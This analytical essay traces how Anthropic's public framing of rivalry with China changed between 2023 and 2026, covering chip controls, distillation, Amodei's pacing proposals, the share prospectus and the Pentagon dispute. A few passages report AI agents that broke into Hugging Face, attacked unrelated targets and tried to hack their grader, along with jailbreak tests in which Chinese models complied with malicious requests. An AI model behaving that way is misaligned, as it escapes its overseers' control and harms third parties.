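Moonshot released Kimi K3 two months after Anthropic's paper. The model narrowed the gap less in hacking than in the coding and text tests that made it famous. In a joint test by the British and American institutes, it beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading American models at turning known weaknesses in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, according to The Decoder. This test covers a narrower skill than AISI's earlier ones, so the results don't contradict each other.

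### Whether a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible

Anthropic wrote only that it "may be possible" to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and gave no calculation. If the gap was seven months in May 2026, Chinese labs would have to make 19 months' worth of American progress in the next 24 months for it to reach 12 months, a modest slowdown to about 80 percent of the American rate. For the gap to reach 24 months in the same period, Chinese progress would have to nearly collapse, to about 30 percent of the American rate.

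Anthropic expected a shortage of compute to cause the slowdown. It cited an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, which found that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The 2026 figure is plausible. Aqib Zakaria estimated in October that China's stock of domestically designed chips was about 3 percent of America's total stock, though his estimate counts chips already in use rather than a year's production, and covers more companies.

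The forecast for 2027 is more doubtful. Huawei's shipments of AI chips in China almost doubled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. If they kept growing at that rate and the chips didn't improve, Nvidia would have to nearly quadruple its output for Huawei's share to fall by half. Huawei's share could still halve if shortages of advanced memory or chipmaking machines stopped its growth, as Anthropic expected. But Nick Brown's warning that China could approach American chip production within a decade shows how much the forecast depends on controlling the machines.

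Anthropic also cited a study that found stricter controls would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If costs fall fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed in January 2025, a country with an eleventh of the compute would need about 21 months to match what the leader can do today. That is within Anthropic's range, which may be based on similar reasoning.

The same calculation does not fit the present. A seven-month lag would mean that China had a little less than half of America's compute, but the late 2026 estimates implied an American advantage of about 11 to 1, even counting smuggled chips and data centres abroad. The models that Epoch and CAISI tested were trained earlier, when the ratio may have been different, but it was probably not as low as 2 to 1. Chinese labs have done much better than their chips alone would predict. Distillation may explain part of this.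 Chinese labs can also learn from published research, and American companies use many of their chips to serve customers instead of training models.

### Whether the gap responds to chip controls

The gap Epoch measured was largest in May 2024, seven months after Washington tightened its chip controls, and had narrowed by 2025. AISI found a smaller lag in cyber tasks in 2026 than in most of 2025. A critic could conclude that the controls don't work. Anthropic again blamed evasion and distillation, and expected the gap to grow if Washington stopped both. Anthropic may be right, but its explanation makes it hard to test whether the controls work, because a wide gap would count as evidence that they do and a narrow one as evidence that they need tightening.

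Anthropic had some evidence from China, where executives at leading labs had named the shortage of compute as one of their main constraints and blamed the export controls for it. Critics often object that the controls help China's own chip industry. Anthropic replied that Beijing's long-running programmes still could not produce enough advanced chips. Other critics say that scarcity forces Chinese labs to invent more efficient methods. Anthropic answered that finding such methods takes a lot of computing, because researchers have to run many experiments, so the side with more chips will tend to find better algorithms too.

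Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, rejected the paper's timetable in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an article in his newsletter, ChinAI. He compared the company's confidence to religious faith and noted that in January 2025 Amodei had expected such AI in 2026 or 2027, but that the date was now 2028. Comparing the dates this way is a little unfair, because Anthropic wrote that it expected the technology to have arrived by 2028, which could still mean 2027.

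Ding's better argument is that new capabilities spread slowly, as he found when he studied more than ten technologies with uses across the whole economy. Electricity, for example, took decades to transform armies, mainly by changing communications, transport and logistics rather than weapons. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, the short-term benefits of chip controls shrink and their long-term drawbacks grow, including a stronger Chinese chip industry and supply chains that later controls cannot reach.

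He also doubted that China would adopt AI faster than America, as it does in Anthropic's second scenario. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, although China has large cloud companies. If he is right, a small gap between American and Chinese models would do America less harm than Anthropic fears.

Ding accepted that AI might differ from earlier technologies if it speeds up its own development, but thought organisations would still take time to adapt. He described an OpenAI team of three engineers who built a product entirely with AI-written code and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up the results. One reader commented that Ding had hardly considered what would happen if AI improved very fast.

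How quickly a new model matters probably varies by field. The Firefox example suggests that it can take only weeks in cybersecurity, where people can use software immediately. But an army that wants drone swarms has to build the drones, train its units and change its tactics. Anthropic's claim about weeks is therefore convincing for hacking, but much less so for military power in general.

Amodei had already answered Ding's argument about long timelines in a footnote to his January essay. He wrote that he would oppose chip sales even if powerful AI were much further off, because China would build its own chip industry anyway, as Anthropic had argued in 2025. In another footnote, he wrote that controls could delay China by at most a few years, until it had its own chips. If both points are right and AI develops slowly, the controls would achieve little, because the delay would end before it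 mattered.

### Whether a lead makes China more cooperative

Anthropic said it supported AI safety talks with Chinese experts and thought such talks were most likely to be productive when America was far ahead. It gave no example of an American lead that had made Beijing more willing to talk.

Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) criticized the company for advising Washington to slow China down instead of advocating dialogue and cooperation. The newspaper is run by the Chinese state, and Beijing would object to chip controls whatever their effect on safety, but Ding made a related point in ChinAI. He welcomed Anthropic's interest in talks and warned that tighter chip controls would undermine them, especially if governments came to rely on features built into chips to verify an agreement. Presumably he meant that America could not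 check Chinese AI through American chips that it had refused to sell. He accepted that the controls might still be justified, but wanted Anthropic to acknowledge this drawback.

Nuclear history gives Anthropic little support. In 1946, when only America had the atomic bomb, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. The two countries agreed their first limits on long-range nuclear weapons in 1972, when their arsenals were roughly equal. A country that is behind has good reason to refuse an agreement that would keep it there. AI may differ, because a Chinese government that feared losing control of its own systems would gain from safety measures even if it was behind. That is a reason to expect talks on common dangers such as accidents and terrorism, whether or not America is ahead.

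A lead held by Anthropic may also put off the people it wants to talk to. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quoted a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, that spread widely that September. Liu feared a society in which a few technology companies controlled most resources and only a small minority could use the best AI. He wanted the most advanced AI to be open and cheap. He did not trust OpenAI or Anthropic to provide it, and he especially did not want Anthropic to control it. He wrote that he kept working on AI because other companies would build it anyway if he stopped. Amodei had made much the same argument about Anthropic in January, saying that if one company did not build powerful AI, others would do so nearly as fast.

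### The dangers closer to home

Ding also objected that Anthropic considered only two futures. The paper left out a future in which America has a commanding lead over China and an American government or company abuses it. That possibility follows from Amodei's January ranking of dangers, which put democratic governments second and AI companies fourth. In May Anthropic wrote that responsibility for AI should rest with elected governments, but did not repeat Amodei's limits on what those governments may do with it.

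In *The Race to What?*, a response to a later essay by Amodei, Bauschard (2026) asked why we should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh manufacturing, energy, alliances and everything else that makes a country strong. He accepted that the United States could not simply stop while China continued. But the May paper assumes that the country that builds the best AI will control it, even though Amodei had written in January that AI systems are unpredictable and difficult to control.

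Anthropic discussed safety mostly as another reason to stay ahead. It repeated Amodei's point that a close race discourages caution in both governments and companies, and added that Chinese labs were less careful. As of the previous year, only three of the 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results. Anthropic also cited a CAISI test that used a common technique for getting around safeguards. A DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. The later test of Kimi K3 had a similar result. According to The Decoder, the model helped the testers with hacking and its safeguards did not stop it.

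Ding was not convinced that a large American lead would make AI safer. In ChinAI he quoted a theoretical paper by Armstrong and colleagues, who found that adding competitors can make a technology race more or less dangerous, depending on the conditions. The finding is only indirect evidence, because it concerns the number of competitors, not the size of one country's lead.

A simpler difficulty is that American labs also race each other. Even in Anthropic's first scenario, several of them are at the frontier in 2028. Competition from OpenAI and Google would still push Anthropic to release models quickly if every Chinese company were two years behind. In January Amodei responded to this problem by repeating his argument that a lead over China would leave time for care, which he now called a "buffer", and adding that laws and industry standards could govern the race among democracies' own companies.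 The May paper calls for this buffer, but none of its three groups of policies would require an American lab to slow down or test its models.

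## September and November 2026: a lead over China as room to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that all American frontier labs slow down, and argued that a larger lead over China would let them do it safely. Anthropic had already tied its own caution that February to a lead over competing companies rather than China.

### The pause condition in the February 2026 policy

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy had committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that commitment in a revision that took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

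Whether a lead gives Anthropic room to pause depends on its closest competitor. Suppose Anthropic is two months ahead of OpenAI and eight months ahead of Moonshot. If it pauses for three months and the others carry on, OpenAI overtakes it, while Moonshot is still five months behind. In 2026 Anthropic's closest competitors were American, so in practice its lead over them determined whether it could pause. A Chinese company would matter only if it caught up with them.

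By June Anthropic had also offered to slow down if every rival did the same, which Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismissed as "a pledge that never has to be kept". According to a summary by analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai, an Anthropic report on the subject argued that a lab that paused alone would fall behind without making the world much safer, so frontier labs in several countries would have to stop together and verify that the others had stopped. On those terms, a pause would depend on Chinese labs as much as American ones.

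### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, known as recursive self-improvement. Second, he was alarmed by the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face in July, attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

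He thought calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Using them to study those dangers would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Now he believed that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, not to stop training them.

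His plan has three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.
2. Frontier labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, which would require help from governments because competition law restricts such agreements.
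3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do so too.

The argument about China comes in at the second step. If American labs slow down together and Chinese labs do not, the Chinese labs will eventually pass them. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) noted that Amodei accepted this limit on how far democracies could slow down. He wanted to loosen it by making the lead over China "as large as possible" (quoted in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*). He mostly proposed measures that Anthropic already supported against chip sales, smuggling and distillation, though The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he also asked for better protection against model theft.

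Amodei thought these measures, if done well, would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", according to People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). He expected AI to matter most geopolitically in those years. American labs could then give up part of the lead to work on safety and still be ahead.

In *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, Puel (2026) asked whether Amodei was changing his doctrine. Amodei's China policy had hardly changed, but he had added a reason for wanting a lead over China. In his essay on DeepSeek, he had wanted one because it would determine which country became dominant, and now he also wanted it to give American companies time.

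He had tried out this argument in his early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk. There he also called the objection that AI legislation would slow America down and let China jump ahead "absolutely correct". By autumn 2026 he was proposing such legislation himself, and chip controls were a large part of his answer to the objection.

Fist, Khan and colleagues had taken a similar position before Amodei, in August, after employees of AI companies called on governments to control the technology's pace. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* advised the United States to extend its lead over China. They thought this would give the country time to manage the risks and a stronger position in negotiations. They were less sure than Amodei about slowing down, and did not know whether its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks.

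*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, pointed out that Amodei wanted the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. Doing both is possible but hard, because if American progress slows by a fifth, Chinese progress has to slow by more than a fifth for the lead to grow.

The plan also needs a government willing to tighten the controls. Trump shared Amodei's wish to stay ahead of China but opposed a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". According to NDTV, his administration had to consider that Beijing could respond to tougher measures by restricting rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones.

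### The waiting period and Anthropic's own delay

In his November 30 essay, Amodei turned the plan into proposals for Congress. He wanted a law that provided for risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole. He opposed any federal law that would stop states from going further.

The speed limit is the most concrete of these. Amodei considered it "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to let a model build its successor without human involvement. He thought models could not yet do this but might soon. Under his proposal, a company that had trained a new frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop more capable ones, and a qualified government agency could extend the wait. This would give people time to study the model before it helped build the next one. He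 compared the rule to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control.

Anthropic set itself a 14-day wait, between a sixth and a quarter of the length Amodei wanted Congress to require. The wait applies to new models that advance the frontier, though Anthropic may still use them for safety work during it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quoted Amodei as saying that the wait might get longer.

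The company had also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. The company had used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Separately, it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it became better at detecting misuse.

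Amodei argued that the United States was far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions and had other ways to hold it back, including the three export bills then before Congress. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi agreed and thought the lead was even safer than Amodei did.

### What a delay costs against each rival

Amodei mentioned American competitors first when he explained how the six-week delay had set Anthropic back. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported that he called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He said their lead over Chinese models was rarely more than six to 12 months. Google released four Gemini 4 models in the same autumn that Anthropic delayed its next model.

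The table shows how much of a lead each delay would use up, counting a month as 30 days. Four months represents a lead over another American lab, seven months is roughly the present lead over China, and 12 months is the top of Amodei's range.

| Delay | Share of a 4-month lead | Share of a 7-month lead | Share of a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 12% | 7% | 4% |
| Six weeks | 35% | 20% | 12% |
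| 60 days | 50% | 29% | 17% |
| 90 days | 75% | 43% | 25% |

A 90-day wait uses a quarter of a 12-month lead but three quarters of a four-month one. A company could probably wait that long without losing its lead if China were its only rival, but it would take a serious risk if another American lab were close behind.

These figures assume that the company waits only once. If it finished a new frontier model every six months, it would wait for 180 days a year, or half of a 12-month lead. Export controls would have to rebuild the lead at about the same rate.

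They also assume, too pessimistically, that the company makes no progress while it waits. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help as without it, according to The Straits Times. If a company lost all of that help for 90 days, it would still make about 45 days' worth of its usual progress, so it would lose about 45 days, or an eighth of a 12-month lead. In practice it would lose less, since it could keep using its older models. But as AI does more of the research, the loss will move closer to the full 90 days.

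The last assumption is that the rival does not slow down when the leader does. This is realistic for American competitors as long as the slowdown is voluntary. If Congress required every American lab to slow down, their order would stay roughly the same and only the lead over China would shrink. That is a good reason for Anthropic to want a law instead of slowing down alone.

The law's effect would depend largely on which models it covered. If it covered only models better than any other company's, which is one way to read Anthropic's own rule, the lab in second place could use its new model immediately and catch up.

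If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs might too, even without a law, because they would have less to follow. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December, estimated that Chinese labs were six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American labs closely. It compared Chinese labs to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader. They train on American models' outputs, adopt methods that American labs have already proved, and sometimes benefit from espionage.

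The writer concluded that restricting American labs' methods, such as their use of AI in research, would noticeably shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. Delaying the release of finished models would roughly preserve the lead and might widen it. The waiting period is a restriction on methods. A company could still release a new model on the first day, and a Chinese lab that got access could use it for its own research while the American company was still waiting. Anthropic's pause on general releases does not have this weakness.

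The estimate also complicates Anthropic's campaign against distillation. A Chinese lab that depends on American models will slow down when American development does. If Anthropic cut the lab off from those models, it would fall further behind at first, but later American delays would slow it less. Amodei might still prefer a single long lead to a close rival that slows down when America does, but he can't count fully on both the lead and the matching slowdown.

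### The Chinese reaction

Two days after the September essay, People's Daily carried a report by the state newspaper Global Times in which several Chinese experts responded. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy, found the essay contradictory because Amodei admitted that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation but still tried to hold China back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who once worked with Amodei, said that an AI company gains political importance and a higher valuation when people see it as "strategic infrastructure".

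The Global Times chooses which experts it quotes, so their agreement isn't evidence of what Chinese specialists generally think. Xiang's objection still has force, because Amodei was asking Beijing to help manage a race while openly planning to increase America's advantage in it. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quoted the newspaper as accusing Amodei of trying to exclude China from the global governance of AI. That accusation goes too far, since Amodei's third step tries to bring China in.

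The reaction among Chinese AI researchers may matter more for the plan. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher who did not want Anthropic to control the best AI, published his blog post the day after Amodei's essay. He compared such control to letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang called the comparison abhorrent, but thought Liu probably saw it as a fair answer to Amodei's accusations against the Chinese system.

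Prominent Chinese media, including the state-owned Yicai, covered the post sympathetically, and users of Chinese technologists' forums overwhelmingly supported it. Some commenters called Anthropic "techno-fascist". Zhang worried that the people in China with the closest contact to American AI researchers were beginning to think that only anti-Chinese ideology drove those researchers. Beijing would probably need these people's technical advice if it ever negotiated a slowdown.

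### Doubts about Amodei's motives

American critics also suspected a commercial purpose. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making a case for stopping open source and concentrating enormous power in Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called the plan "Skynet with a press office". He told readers to watch the regulator, because Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it. He expected rules for frontier labs to let established companies shut out newcomers.

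In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and wanted regulation. He objected to letting the industry regulate itself, especially on the advice of someone whose company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei partly answered this objection in November by writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

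Tech Trenches examined what Anthropic had given up with the six-week delay. Nobody outside the company had seen the original November date or would see training begin. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a business risk in its October share prospectus. Meanwhile, it had released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and two other models ten days before its shares began trading. The writer still believed Anthropic had postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

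The prospectus is probably the best evidence that the delay was real. Outsiders cannot tell from it how much Anthropic gave up, because they cannot know whether the company would have been ready to start in November. An evaluator with the access Amodei proposed could check this.

Other critics accepted Amodei's motives but thought he would weaken America. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Bauschard questioned Amodei and Leavy's shared premise that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He asked which capabilities the lead would concern, how large it would be and how long it would last. Without some answer, it is hard to say how much of its own lead America could safely give up.

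### Whether an agreement with China should come first

A government that slows its own companies before it has an agreement may lose some of its leverage to get one. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, addressed this problem in *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026). The article did not oppose slowing down, but it held that Washington would have to get serious about ensuring that China showed restraint in return.

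The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had put international coordination before serious domestic regulation in its proposal *AI 2040: Plan A*. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the group acknowledged that the reverse order might be better in practice, partly because American rules would slow China too, and America could later try to extend them into an international agreement.

Amodei is closer to this second view. In September he wrote that the three steps need not come strictly in order, but that he expected some to be much harder than others. He added that the only step Anthropic could take alone was the one at home. In November he described the third step as pursuing coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and praised the White House for agreeing to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But he still called stopping or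 pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

thezvi wanted him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. Amodei's fear of authoritarian states would not apply to such a pause, but he had two other objections, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely. If those are enough by themselves, the argument about China does less work in his case against a pause than it appears to.

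The New Indian Express described four levels of possible agreement in the September essay, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. At the third level, America and China would limit recursive self-improvement. Amodei's model for this was the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles. The columnist objected that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference, but China would have to let them into its labs, and America would have to let China inspect American labs.

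The columnist also cited a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. The columnist thought Amodei was trying to prevent this by restricting the follower's chips. In the model, however, the sprint ends when the follower starts to see losing control of AI as more harmful. If the model is right, warnings about incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face could do more than chip controls to make China slow down. The columnist counted three paragraphs on chips in Amodei's essay and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing.

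## How the documents differ, and what could explain the change

In March 2023 Anthropic published an essay that named no rival. By November 2026 Amodei was asking Congress to slow American AI companies, and to tighten chip controls on China so that it would not overtake the United States in the meantime. The table lists the main documents and decisions in between.

| Date and document | Rival | State or company | Main fear | Main remedy |
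|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023, "Core views on AI safety" | None named; "corporations or nations" that race | Both | Careless use of unsafe systems | Safety research on frontier models |
| April 2023, fundraising deck | OpenAI | Company | Falling too far behind to catch up | $5 billion for compute |
| July 2023, Senate testimony | Unnamed "adversaries" | State | Losing the American lead; biological weapons | Secure chip supply; compulsory safety tests |
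| October 2024, "Machines of Loving Grace" | "Autocracies", with China mentioned in passing | State | Authoritarian military power and repression | A coalition of democracies that withholds chips |
| January 2025, op-ed and DeepSeek essay | China | State | Chinese military dominance | Tighter chip controls |
| July 2025, message to staff | Other AI companies, unnamed | Company | Falling behind for lack of capital | Gulf investment |
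| September 2025, ownership rule | Chinese-controlled companies | Both | Espionage, copying, lost markets | Refusing them service |
| January 2026, "The Adolescence of Technology" | The CCP, then democracies, other states with data centres, and AI companies | Both | A seizure of power | Chip controls; civil liberties laws |
| February 2026, distillation accusations | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax | Company | Copying of Claude | Better detection; chip controls |
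| May 2026, *2028* | The CCP | State | China nearly level in AI | Chip controls; a distillation law; American AI exports |
| September 2026, "We Must Pace the Frontier" | China and other American labs | Both | Losing control of AI | An agreed slowdown; a larger lead over China |
| October 2026, share prospectus | Cloud providers; competitors in less regulated regions | Mostly company | Lost customers, copying, political backlash | Investors' money |
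| November 2026, second pacing essay | China and other American labs | Both | AI that builds its successor unsupervised | A waiting period; three export bills |

### A new rival, a new emphasis or a new audience

Anthropic had already named a state as a rival by July 2023. The documents of 2025 and 2026 added Chinese companies, beginning with DeepSeek in January 2025. American companies remained rivals throughout, and were most prominent when Anthropic was raising money or deciding how long it could delay a model.

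In 2023 Amodei spent a few minutes of a long interview on China, and in May 2026 Anthropic published a whole paper about the CCP. Biological weapons, the main subject of his Senate testimony, became one danger among several.

Anthropic testified to Senate subcommittees in July 2023 and again in December 2025. In 2023, Amodei avoided the word "China" even when senators used it. In 2025, the company's witness, Tarun Chhabra, spoke directly about Chinese labs. The audience was much the same both times, so it can't explain the change.

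In July 2025, Anthropic urged the US government to keep Nvidia's H20 chip from China, while Amodei told his staff that the company needed Gulf money to keep up with other AI companies. Anyone who reads only what Anthropic wrote for the government will therefore overestimate how far China had replaced domestic competitors as the company's main rival.

Neither comparison is perfect, because Chhabra is a national security specialist and Amodei a scientist, and a funding decision naturally brings commercial competitors to mind. Still, both the date and the audience seem to matter.

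### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic made its share prospectus public on October 26, 2026. Shareholders can sue a company that hid a serious risk, so its lawyers list every risk they can think of, and Anthropic's list ran to more than 90 pages. A risk's inclusion is therefore weak evidence of how much it worries Anthropic, and the way the company classified its risks is more informative.

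It described commercial competition as coming mainly from other technology companies. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warned of major cloud providers that sell their own AI models. Anthropic rents computing power from several of them, and they could favour their own products in price or in access to that computing power. Reuters compiled its own list of Anthropic's competitors, which appeared in CNA's *Anthropic's IPO*. It named OpenAI as the most direct competitor, along with Google and Elon Musk's SpaceX, and included no Chinese company.

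Anthropic presented China mainly as a source of political and legal trouble. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) goes through these disclosures point by point. Anthropic warned that the US government might stop it from serving customers connected with China, that the Chinese government might retaliate against American models, and that a conflict over Taiwan could disrupt the supply of advanced chips for years. It repeated its accusation that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used Claude, and described its model weights (the trained parameters) as a target for state espionage.

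Two of the warnings were about competition. Anthropic wrote that strict rules in America and other Western countries could let competitors in less regulated regions innovate and grow faster. Amodei was trying to answer this objection to AI laws with chip controls. Anthropic also warned that companies that distilled its models could sell similar products more cheaply and without its safety controls.

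In a letter at the front of the prospectus, the seven founders listed "authoritarian abuse" as one of four kinds of AI risk, alongside misuse, loss of control and economic disruption. They wrote that authoritarian governments might use AI to build surveillance states and make themselves harder to remove. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic's Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026), they responded to this risk in a single sentence, which committed the company to work with free societies as a "counterweight". Neither passage names a country. Five months earlier, Anthropic had presented the same danger to policymakers as one posed by the CCP.

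Alex Randall of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns on the harms of technology, objected that foreign dictatorships are not the only danger. Amodei had made the same point in January 2026, when he ranked democracies second among the dangers.

### An early belief, voiced later

The most charitable explanation is that Anthropic's leaders always thought an authoritarian government must not lead in AI, and only later said so prominently. If so, there should be early traces of the belief, and it should also appear when the company was not lobbying.

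Amodei asked the Senate to keep chips from adversaries in 2023, when no Chinese company was taking Anthropic's customers. In his July 2025 message to staff, he kept his objection to giving AI hardware to governments he called dictatorships, although it would have been convenient to drop it because he was explaining why Anthropic should take money from such governments.

In its March 2023 essay, Anthropic explained at length why it built frontier models, but it did not list the need to stay ahead of a foreign government as a reason. Either the company held this belief less strongly at the time or it chose to leave it out. Amodei may have had a general view about authoritarian governments and worked out its consequences for China later.

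A constant belief also cannot explain by itself why the emphasis grew, but it could in combination with Amodei's forecasts. Between 2023 and 2026 his expected date for very powerful AI moved little, so the expected wait shrank from several years to one or two. Someone who thinks a decisive technology is about to arrive will talk more about who gets it first, even if nothing has changed in Beijing or Washington.

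### More capable Chinese labs

If Anthropic was reacting to Chinese progress, it should have become more worried after Chinese labs released strong models, and it should have talked about those labs in particular.

This explanation fits Anthropic's statements about companies well. Anthropic began to discuss Chinese labs as competitors only after DeepSeek's success, and accused them of distillation a year later. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that by October 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot was selling a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at half the price of Anthropic's flagship, Claude Opus 5.5.

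This explanation works less well for the Chinese state. Amodei published the entente strategy in October 2024, and his *Wall Street Journal* op-ed came out two weeks before R1 made DeepSeek famous. By Epoch AI's measure, the gap between the best American and Chinese models was at its widest only five months before the entente essay, though Amodei may have cared more about what Chinese models could do than about how far they trailed. He also played down DeepSeek's achievement when he could easily have exaggerated it.

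Progress by Chinese labs explains much of Anthropic's concern with copying and cheap competitors, but little of Amodei's original argument. That argument was about what an authoritarian government would do with powerful AI if it had enough chips, and it would have applied even to a country whose labs were two years behind.

### A government receptive to arguments about China

One possible explanation is that Anthropic talked about China because that was the argument the new administration would listen to. If so, we would expect the documents to change after the November 2024 election, match the administration's wording, and leave out subjects the administration dislikes.

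The timing partly fits this explanation. Amodei and Pottinger addressed their op-ed to the incoming administration by name, and Anthropic borrowed Trump's word "dominance" in March 2025. The May 2026 paper also fits, since it left out the limits on democratic governments that Amodei had proposed in January.

But officials in Washington had been listening to arguments about China for years, and the Biden administration had restricted chip sales to China since 2022. Trump's officials were less sympathetic to Anthropic's position on chips. They dropped the diffusion rule and approved sales of the H200 to China, while Anthropic kept asking for restrictions. A company that only wanted to please them would have supported the sales, as Nvidia did, or said nothing.

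Anthropic's defence work also began before Trump took office. On November 7, 2024, two days after the election, it announced that American intelligence and defence agencies could use Claude through Palantir, a data analysis contractor, and Amazon's cloud service. The companies must have negotiated most of the arrangement before they knew who had won. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million, and gave similar ones to Google, OpenAI and xAI.

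Even if the Pentagon had spent the full amount of the agreement in one year, it would have equaled only about 4 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, which CNA reported as $4.59 billion. Anthropic estimated that its ownership rule cost it about as much in lost Chinese business. The contracts mattered more for access and reputation than for money. In their letter, the founders wrote that they already worked with the federal government, many states and American allies in areas including "intelligence collection".

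Several people with government experience joined Anthropic or its governing bodies in the same period:

- Tarun Chhabra had coordinated technology policy on Joe Biden's National Security Council.
- Elizabeth Kelly had been the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, also under Biden.
- Richard Fontaine, head of the think tank CNAS, became a trustee of the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board. He joined in June 2025, the month CNAS published its estimates of chip smuggling.
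- Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, joined the board in February 2026.

Courting Trump would explain why Anthropic appointed Liddell, but not why it hired Biden's officials, which gave critics such as David Sacks another reason to distrust the company. The Biden hires make more sense if Anthropic wanted people who already believed in chip controls and knew how to write them.

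Anthropic's hires from Washington may also explain part of the change in language. People who work on China there often say "the CCP", partly to distinguish the party from the Chinese people, and Anthropic started using the term after hiring some of them. The new wording may therefore reflect who was writing the documents as much as a change in the company's views.

### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's usage policy bars customers from using its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Trump responded in February 2026 by telling all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" to national security. Anthropic disclosed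 in its prospectus that officials had also suggested forcing it to drop the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

Anthropic sued, and in August a federal district court largely agreed that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It told investors that the dispute could significantly harm its reputation however the litigation ended, and could lead customers to delay or give up purchases.

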